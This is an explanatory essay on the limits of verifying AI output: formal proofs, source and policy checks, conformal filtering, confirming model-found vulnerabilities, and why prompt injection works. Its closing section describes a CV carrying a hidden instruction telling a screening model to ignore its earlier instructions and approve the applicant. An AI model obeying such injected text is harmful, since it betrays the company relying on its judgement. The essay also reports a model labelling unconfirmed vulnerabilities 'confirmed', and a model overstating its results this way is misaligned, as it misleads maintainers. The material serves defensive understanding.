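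Most specifications also describe a program's results but not its timing. Cryptographic code, like Django's password check, should not reveal secrets through how long it takes to run. Trail of Bits points out that most programming languages have no way to state this requirement, though the company has extended LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to preserve it. A verified program may also be slow. In five cases in *Vero*, agents replaced an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The theorems about xv6 guarantee that any response the system gives will be permitted, but not that it will respond.

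A proof also does not cover threats that its specification leaves out. The xv6 theorems do not rule out one program learning another's secrets. Ebner's theorem does not by itself rule out the engine writing the wrong data to memory it is allowed to use, although the proof establishes stronger intermediate results that rule out the usual attacks. The repaired invoice page still shows a customer's invoices to anyone who types that customer's name. If its specification requires only that the page return all the invoices for the name entered, and no others, the page meets it and a checker will accept the proof.

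## Checking answers against sources and written rules

Code has an exact meaning, so software can run it, test it or prove theorems about it. Ordinary sentences are harder to check. If a chatbot tells an employee "You can take parental leave in May", whether that is true depends on the company's handbook, the employee's contract and what "can" means here. Most true sentences have no specification that a machine could check them against, so software can only compare an answer with something people have prepared in advance, such as a collection of documents, a set of logical rules, or a sample of answers they have marked true or false. These comparisons provide useful guarantees, but all of them are narrower than a guarantee that the answer is true.

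### Answers drawn from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. This helps a great deal when the search succeeds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, asked models for short biographies of little-known people. A small model, Qwen3-4B, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the person's Wikipedia page.

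A model can still misread a document or invent a passage. To catch inventions, a developer can require the model to support every claim with an exact quotation and name its source. Ordinary software then searches the named document for the quotation and rejects the answer if it is missing. This check is deterministic and needs little computing power. It would have caught the invented court quotation in Deloitte's report if the software had had access to the judgment. However, a quotation can match the source exactly and still not support the claim.

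In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). Legal publishers had advertised such tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

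| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it failed to fully answer so many questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

Many of the errors would pass a quotation check. One case concerned Linden, the company that runs the virtual world Second Life. The court's opinion contains the words "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised this protection, when it was only describing Linden's announcement. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a real judgment, but left out that the judgment had struck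 the law down.

LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis later explained that it was not promising perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. A fixed rule can guarantee that a link leads to a real case, but lawyers also need the case to support the argument.

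A fixed rule can even make errors harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law, and its AI tool sometimes made claims based on such cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out flagged cases. If so, the claim stays in the answer, but the reader doesn't see the citation that would have exposed the error.

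These percentages are out of date. The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), covers the same tools, but LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* reports that both companies have since released new ones, Protégé in January 2025 and CoCounsel in August 2025.

More recent figures cover a closely related task, deciding whether a document supports an answer. Exact matching cannot do this, so developers usually give the job to another model. An, Bayless and colleagues tested several such judges in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, using 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. There were 377 right answers and 186 that were wrong or had no basis in the document. The researchers made most of the wrong ones by altering right ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. With a published prompt that asks about the whole response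 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 88 percent of the right answers but also 49 percent of the wrong ones. A stricter prompt lowered those rates to 35 percent and 6 percent.

### Turning a policy into logic

An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), built a system called ARC that leaves the final decision to a solver instead of a model. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. AWS sells it as Automated Reasoning checks, a service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about matters such as refunds, insurance and leave. AWS announced the preview in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. It announced the general release in *Automated Reasoning checks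 is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promising "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules.

ARC works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the written policy in sections and translates each one into variables and logical rules. Software returns malformed rules to the model for repair, and then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing.
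2. People can review the rules, which ARC also displays in simple English, and test them on sample questions. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
4. A solver compares the premises and conclusion with the rules and returns a verdict.

Suppose a company has this policy: "Employees with at least 12 months' service may take paid parental leave. Employees on temporary contracts may not take paid parental leave." A model might translate it into two rules, with an arrow for "if ... then":

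- months ≥ 12 → paidLeave
- temporary → not paidLeave

These rules contradict each other for a temporary employee with 14 months' service, since one makes `paidLeave` true and the other makes it false. ARC returns "Impossible" for any answer about such an employee. An and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in the airline Ryanair's refund policy. It first rules out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let on board.

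The company's HR department confirms that temporary staff are an exception, and changes the first rule to:

- months ≥ 12 and not temporary → paidLeave

ARC can now check answers about individual employees:

| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, 14 months' service | May take paid leave | Valid |
| Permanent, 14 months' service | May not take paid leave | Invalid |
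| 14 months' service | May take paid leave | Satisfiable |
| Permanent, 8 months' service | May not take paid leave | Satisfiable |

The verdict is "Valid" if the solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false, and establishes that there is none. For a permanent employee with 14 months' service, the first rule makes `paidLeave` true, so no such case exists. "Satisfiable" means the answer is consistent with the rules but does not follow from them. If the question does not mention the type of contract, the solver finds one case where the answer is right and another where it is wrong, and ARC returns both. The chatbot can then ask about the contract.

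Neither rule covers the case in the last row of the table, an employee with eight months' service. The policy grants paid leave to employees after 12 months but doesn't limit it to them. Most people would assume that limit, but somebody in HR has to decide whether to add it.

A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer. The solver found a counterexample in which the visitor buys park credit at a discount and gets in for about $35.34, even though using credit reduces the senior discount.

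The solver is deterministic, but its inputs come from language models. Suppose an employee writes, "I've worked here for 14 months through an agency." The models have to decide whether agency work counts as a temporary contract. If they translate it as permanent employment, the solver will produce a logically valid proof that the employee may take paid leave. ARC compares the three translations and by default returns "TranslationAmbiguous" unless they all agree. This catches mistakes that only one or two models make, but if all three overlook the agency, the translation gets the highest possible confidence score.

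### How reliable is the result?

An and colleagues report that ARC exceeds 99 percent soundness. In the usual sense of "sound", that would be a contradiction in terms, but they use the word for a measured rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

The evaluation ran each of the 563 test answers three times, giving 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 were on right answers and 558 on wrong ones. Nobody had reviewed the rules that ARC extracted from the documents. The table compares ARC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a judge.

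| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| ARC, two of three translations agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| ARC, all three agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 (35.4%) | 35 (6.3%) | 97.9% | 8.0% |
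| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 97.1% | 7.3% |

Repeated translation removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed 148 of the 317 right ones. In its strictest setting, ARC failed to confirm 85 percent of the right answers.

The soundness figure overstates ARC's safety for some purposes. A system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. The figure also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If every answer were wrong, ARC would approve 1.8 percent of them and its soundness would fall to 98.2 percent. An and colleagues chose this measure because companies said they wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. But a customer who acts on an answer marked "Valid" needs to know how often such answers are wrong, which was about one in 18 in this test. By that measure, ARC did only slightly better than Sonnet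 4.5 with extended thinking, which confirmed almost four times as many right answers.

Human review improves the rules. In a test of 62 statements and answers about Ryanair's refund policy, ARC confirmed 25 percent of the right answers before people spent several hours correcting the extracted rules, and 45.5 percent afterward. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero. However, only 18 of the test items were wrong, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 percent. The reviewers had also used some of the test items while correcting the rules.

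Low confirmation rates support Livshits's objection that such systems leave too much for people to settle. An and colleagues reply that the chatbot can often revise its answer using ARC's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked "Valid" from 9 to 46 percent. However, ARC both guided the revisions and judged the revised answers, and the same weakness makes many results from code-repair loops hard to trust. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

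### Does the logic mean what the text means?

*Position* (2026) argues that if a model translates sentences into logical formulas and a sound solver decides which to accept, the system still certifies what it accepts, whereas using a model as the judge makes certification probabilistic. This is true of the formula, but a proof about the formula helps the user only if the formula means the same as the original sentence, which no solver can yet check.

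One way to partly test a translation of a rule into logic is to translate the logic back into English, then translate that English into logic again. A solver can check whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, applies this test to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Without repairs, the share of rules with equivalent formulas ranged from 44.7 percent (Claude Opus 4.6 on traffic law) to 66.2 percent (GPT-5.2 on wildlife law).

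A mistake in either of the later steps can also make the formulas differ, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the original translation alone. An unfaithful translation can pass the test too. If a model drops an exception in the first step, the English version will also lack it, and the two formulas will be equivalent. Still, the test is informative, because after repairs, a separate language model found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning in rules that failed the test as in rules that passed.

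Some systems score much higher on cleaner material. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate requirements into a logic for sequences of events and uses the differences between their formulas to guide corrections. It reached 96.4 and 100 percent accuracy on two benchmarks, but only after its developers had removed 48 percent of the original data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. With driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, since a translator cannot express a rule about streetcars without a defined variable for them.

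A verdict can also be misleading when the policy lacks a variable for a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who states, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, ARC may mark the statement "Valid". AWS also warns that the service does not protect against prompt injection and only reports its findings, so the company using it has to write the code that withholds an unconfirmed answer.

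*CPUNeSy* (2026) describes software that compares each proposed fact or rule with a source record before accepting it, and then verifies every logical step from the accepted facts to the answer. This makes it easier to trace a conclusion to its sources. But when the sources are ordinary text, a model still extracts the facts, so an extraction error can pass through all the later steps.

### Removing doubtful claims

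Many questions have no written policy to check answers against. For these, a developer can set an acceptable error rate and have software remove the claims most likely to be false. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) show how to do this with a mathematical bound on how often an answer still contains a falsehood.

Their method needs a score for each claim. One option is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of those answers contain the claim. The bound holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores lead the software to remove more true claims.

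Suppose a developer has 100 calibration questions and will allow 10 percent of answers to contain a false claim:

1. The model answers all 100 questions. Software, usually with a model's help, splits each answer into separate claims and scores them.
2. People mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If an answer about Abraham Lincoln contains the false claim that he was born in Idaho, with a score of 2, the threshold has to be just above 2. Any true claims with lower scores are lost too.
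4. The software sorts the 100 thresholds and takes the 91st smallest. In general, with n questions and a permitted error rate of α, it takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91.
5. For every new question, the software removes all claims that score below this threshold.

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 100 calibration questions, so every ordering of the 101 questions is equally likely. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. Ignoring ties, this threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 thresholds, counting from the lowest. The chosen threshold is high enough if the new one has a rank of 91 or less, which has a probability of 91/101, or about 90.1 percent.

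Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4. Only about 30 percent of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. The method could raise that share to 80 percent by removing about half of the claims. For example, it removed the date and place of birth and three award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept the outline of his career. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by roughly 15 percentage points. In mathematics, removing only about a tenth produced a similar gain.

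An answer with no claims left counts as correct because it contains nothing false. Chen and colleagues found that demanding high factuality often produced empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had the right source document. They also found that a small model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim did the scoring as well as or better than larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

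### Why an attacker can defeat the average

The bound applies to the average over similar questions, not to each question. Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's questions are about well-known people, and 98 percent of its filtered answers to them contain no false claims. The other 10 percent are about obscure people, and only 20 percent of the filtered answers to those contain no false claims. The overall rate is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 20 = 90.2 percent, so the chatbot meets its target. But someone who asks only about obscure people will get a false claim in 80 percent of answers. Like Suzuki and colleagues' result, the bound assumes that nobody picks questions to cause errors.

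The bound also holds only on average over the calibration samples a developer might draw. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across samples. A developer with a 90 percent target and an unlucky sample could easily end up nearer 80 percent. A larger sample reduces this risk.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption of similarity fails. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers by other models, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply as they replaced more of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target, but made the threshold so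 strict that many more answers ended up empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning, where removing one step can leave later steps without support. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to cases where users' questions differ from the calibration questions, which may help when a company's customers gradually change.

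### Choosing between the methods

| | Exact quotation | ARC | Conformal factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The quoted words appear in the named document | The translated conclusion follows from the translated rules | On average, at least a chosen share of answers contain no false claim |
| What it leaves out | Whether the words support the claim | Whether either translation is faithful | Any individual answer, and questions unlike the calibration set |
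| What goes unanswered | Claims with no passage to quote | 85% of right answers in the main test, 54.5% for one reviewed policy | About half of the claims in biographies, 10 to 25% in easier tasks |
| Who maintains it | Whoever keeps the documents current | Someone who understands the policy and can review rules | Someone who can mark sample answers true or false |

Only the quotation check guarantees anything about the actual text, and its guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the question. It suits work where a person will read the cited passage anyway, such as legal research. The solver's guarantee also holds for every input the solver receives, but an attacker can look for wording that the models mistranslate. ARC makes most sense for a stable policy with clear conditions, where a company can review the rules and send unconfirmed answers to staff. Conformal factuality needs neither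 a source document nor a written policy, but it is a poor defence against anyone trying to obtain a false answer.

All three methods need updating when the policy changes. Suppose the company raises the service requirement for parental leave from 12 months to 18. For the quotation check, someone has to replace the old handbook, or the software will keep accepting accurate quotations from a policy that no longer applies. For ARC, someone has to update the rule and rerun the tests. For conformal factuality, someone has to re-mark the calibration answers about leave, because some claims that were true are now false.

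## Confirming vulnerabilities that a model reports

Showing that a program is insecure is much easier than proving it secure, because a single input that makes the program misbehave establishes a flaw, and anyone can check that input by running the program. A language model can therefore suggest flaws freely, and ordinary software can discard the ones that fail. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from the Austrian university JKU Linz, argues that language models are currently most useful where a deterministic program can check their output.

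### How a program confirms a flaw

The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the code and proposes a flaw, such as a place where the program may write past the end of a block of memory.
2. It writes a test input that should make the fault happen.
3. Software runs the program on that input in an isolated machine and watches for a sign of the fault.
4. If the sign appears, the software attaches the input to the report so that others can repeat the test. If not, the model revises its idea or drops it.

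A crash is the simplest sign that a reported vulnerability is real. But a program can damage its own memory and keep running, so testers also use memory-error detectors, which check each memory access and stop the program at the first bad one. Other flaws let an outsider cross a security boundary without damaging memory. Testers can check for these with harmless data or code. To test whether a web service reveals private files, they can put a random string in a private file and see whether the service returns it. Software can also open a page in a browser and check whether a harmless test script runs, which would show that the page runs scripts written by strangers.

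The security company XBOW calls its checking programs validators. Livshits cites XBOW's work as evidence that tools based on language models find flaws even in software that human experts have already examined.

### Reports without confirmation

When nobody has tested a reported vulnerability, the people who receive the report have to check it themselves. This became a serious burden for the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and billions of other devices. During 2025 they received so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports altogether.

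Two months later, invented flaws had nearly disappeared from the reports curl received, according to *High-Quality Chaos* by its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them were written with AI. Of these reports, 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In an informal poll, more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend.

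Even a strong model's own confirmation did not reliably show that a vulnerability was real. In May 2026, curl received an analysis of its code by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to its note on method, they were confirmed by inspecting the source code again. curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, but that AI tools in general find flaws significantly better than any traditional analyser.

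The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a small direct test of unconfirmed judgement. The organisers gave the finalists' automated systems 13 alerts, eight genuine and five false. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that two systems that relied mainly on a language model's opinion judged ten and nine of the alerts correctly. A system that called every alert genuine would have got eight right.

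Making a model more cautious can reduce false alarms, but the model then misses more vulnerabilities. Livshits summarises a study by Fei and colleagues that tested leading models on JavaScript projects. The models missed over 75 percent of real vulnerabilities when the researchers strictly limited false alarms. They often relied on clues such as file names and comments instead of what the code did.

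Findings also vary between scans of the same code. Google's Chrome security team says in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that it scans code with models several times for this reason, and because newer models find more. The team gives no figures for how much the results differ. Extra scans can catch flaws that a model sometimes misses, but they don't help when it misreads code the same way every time.

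### What confirmed detection has found

DARPA's contest mostly rewarded findings that a machine could check. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

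They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in other widely used software during a follow-up scheme that ended in March 2026.

Language models contributed much to the contest systems' results. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of partly random inputs, on the same planted flaws. It found 34, including only four of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Many of those required an input in a complicated format to trigger them, such as a valid PDF containing a particular form, which random changes almost never produce. A model can read the code that handles the format and write a suitable file.

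The checks sometimes failed. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each test once discarded a correct finding. Another let a number grow too large for its type, which the usual memory-error detector ignores, and only one team used the right detector. The winning team's system also wrongly treated real crashes as confirmation of two false alerts. Confirmation therefore requires the right detector, enough runs and a check that the fault is the one the model reported.

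Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches for vulnerabilities, divides the work in the same way. Google Project Zero (2024) announced its first real-world find, a memory error in the database program SQLite, which the developers fixed the day they heard about it. By August 2025, Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software, including the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick (Storyboard18, *Google's AI bug hunter reports 20 new security flaws*, 2025). A Google spokesperson said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that an expert then checked it before Google reported it (Dataconomy, 2025). In another case, Google found an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, before they could use it, by combining Big Sleep with intelligence about their plans.

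Big Sleep now runs every day on proposed changes to Chrome. Google's systems also automatically test incoming reports on the relevant operating systems and browser versions. In two releases in 2026, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, though that total covers fixes from every source.

In February 2026, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They focused on memory errors because crashes and detectors can confirm them. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the rest, and human researchers validated each finding.

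Some of these flaws had survived years of fuzzing. Claude tried fuzzing GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, and reading its code, both without success. It then looked through the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and searched for other places that needed the same fix. It confirmed the flaw with a file that crashed the program. A library for GIF images had a subtler flaw. It assumed that compressing data always makes it smaller, which is nearly always true. Carlini and colleagues note that tests covering every line and branch of the code could still have missed the exception.

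Outside groups have had similar success. In January 2026, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, announced twelve vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, relays the security company AISLE's report that its AI system discovered all twelve.

These results are evidence against the claim that language models are unfit for security work. A wrong suggestion does little harm if a test discards it before anyone has to read it, which weakens the case for keeping models out of high-risk uses, as Marcus and Hamiel advise. The results are still consistent with the critics' narrower point, since a model's suggestion became dependable only after something other than the model checked it.

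### When a confirmed fault is only a bug

A test can show that a fault exists without showing that it matters for security. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and sent it 112 reports after scanning nearly 6,000 files. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla had asked for all crashing inputs, including those that might have no effect on security.

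The researchers also tested whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks. To count as a success, an attack had to read and write a file on a test machine where the researchers had switched off some of the browser's defences. It succeeded with only two flaws in several hundred attempts. The other flaws may still be dangerous, because a more capable attacker might have succeeded.

curl's experience gives a clearer comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a test that reproduced the fault. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts with those on the Mythos analysis.

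| Claims sent to curl | Number | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026, checked by rereading the code | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026, with reproducing tests | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the 45 claims with tests attached, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities. The first sample is tiny, and curl had become stricter in the meantime about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the reports are high in quality but classify bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. One report was dangerously wrong because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

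Many of the reports curl now receives involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The faults are real, but fixing them protects few users or none. Someone still has to read each report, and Stenberg complains that AI-written ones run to hundreds of lines. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, against an April forecast of about 50. Since late October it has handled less serious reports in public, partly so that more people can help. The maintainers say they are close to the limit of what they can manage.

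Models can also misjudge how severe a flaw is. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. Anthropic reports that 90.6 percent of those assessed were real, but the reviewers agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4 percent.

Human review also limits how quickly confirmed flaws lead to repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public figures, which show 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities by 22 May and only 97 known patches. According to the security company VulnCheck, just 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it.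 Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but until they are public, outsiders cannot check most of the totals, although individual maintainers can check the findings for which they receive evidence.

### Rare flaws and stronger attackers

Livshits calls using AI checkers and AI attackers to secure AI-written code "fighting fire with fire". The objection to this, as to testing, is that a search with a fixed budget will miss flaws on rarely used paths, such as an error that occurs only at a particular moment under heavy load.

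A defender also has to search safely, and cannot knock a live service offline to test for a flaw. An attacker can ignore that restriction, concentrate on a single target for months, and learn from partial clues such as crashes and delays. Suppose each scan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw. A defender who scans ten times will miss it 99 percent of the time, while an attacker who scans 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of finding it.

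Livshits adds that attackers may have private models or more powerful hardware, and that next year's tools may break code that withstands today's. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The runs had safeguards off and no active defenders. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the network.

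A confirmed flaw is certain, but a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the scanner was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the scanner would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 17 percent. If the flaw is on a rare path and the scanner would find it only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to just under 49 percent. Developers can measure how often a scanner finds planted or known flaws, but unknown flaws may be harder to find.

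JKU Linz replies that a scanner that misses a flaw leaves the defender no worse off than with no scanner. That is true as long as nobody skips other precautions because of a clean scan.

Defenders have advantages that Livshits gives little weight. They can scan code before attackers see it, and in May 2026 alone Google's tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching Chrome's users. Once a system has received a good patch, attackers can no longer use the flaw against it. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to remove the obvious flaws first, leaving ones that are harder to find. But those would also be worth more to attackers, who can use one flaw against many targets, and some older devices cannot be patched.

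Mozilla is more optimistic. A reader commenting on Stenberg's April post quotes a passage in which Mozilla argues that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that developers can now find them all. Another reader replies that developers keep adding new defects. Google also warns that a small change in one part of a program can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable, so a clean result may no longer hold after the next update.

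Patches can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the inputs that triggered the contest's planted flaws. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, reviewers found mistakes in 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. Others blocked only the path the test had used, leaving the underlying flaw in place.

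Scanning makes flaws harder to find, but an attacker may still find one. For kinds of flaw that a specification can describe, a proof that none exist is a stronger defence.

### Flaws with no automatic test

The most impressive totals come from the flaws that are easiest to confirm. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with a logic error continues to function, so it doesn't crash and a memory-error detector has nothing to catch. Such flaws are common. Of curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Memory-error detectors detect much the same mistakes, so they would probably have missed most of the other 67.

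A missing permission check is a typical example of a flaw that is hard to confirm automatically. Software can easily log in as one customer and request another customer's invoices. If the invoices appear, the software cannot determine whether this is a flaw without a written rule about who may see what, because the first customer might be an accountant who manages both accounts. A design mistake can be even harder to confirm because the system may work exactly as intended, as one British bank's cash machines did when they checked PINs.

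Other flaws have only a rough test. A time limit can detect a program that hangs, but it cannot distinguish an endless loop from slow work. Zhang and colleagues also found that different hangs were hard to tell apart. In one program in DARPA's contest, an easily triggered hang kept blocking the search for others deeper in the code.

Chrome's developers are trying to supply some of the missing rules by writing files that describe which parts of the browser should trust which. A second model uses these files to review the first model's findings. The files give both models a standard to work from, but where no test exists, the verdict still depends on a model's judgement. Google lets developers overrule the severity ratings that its automated system assigns.

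## Why models confuse instructions with data

Developers can fix a bug in ordinary code once someone finds it. But prompt injection exploits the way language models read text, so the risk remains even if the software around the model has no bugs.

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. Its software puts the instruction "Score whether this CV meets our requirements" before each CV and sends both to the model. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model does so, it has treated part of the CV, which the company supplied as data, as an instruction. The candidate only had to submit a CV. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published in December 2025.

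### One stream of tokens

The company's software records which words came from the company and which from the candidate, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens and uses all of it to predict the next token. Many systems put markers between the parts to show where the instructions end and the document begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them.

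Bhattarai and Vu add that a person's authority to give an instruction depends on the situation, not the text. For example, the head of recruitment has the authority to say "Approve this candidate", but the candidate does not.

A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in the program's manual. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write text that influences this judgement.

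David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check whom it is acting for. David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model this way, because it does not firmly separate its owner's words from anyone else's.

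### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Telephone networks once had a similar problem because they carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, which let callers forge the tones. The industry fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and also discusses SQL injection. It argues that the lasting fixes for such problems came from separating data from commands, not from getting better at recognising malicious data.

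The repaired invoice page relies on such a separation. The database parses the command before it fills in the customer's name. It can do this because SQL's grammar determines which parts of a command are operations and which are values.

English has no such grammar. "Please forward this to the finance team" could be an instruction, a quotation or an example in a training manual, and the sentence looks the same in each case. Sending the CV separately wouldn't be enough either, because the model has to combine the CV with the company's requirements to score it. David C writes that a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

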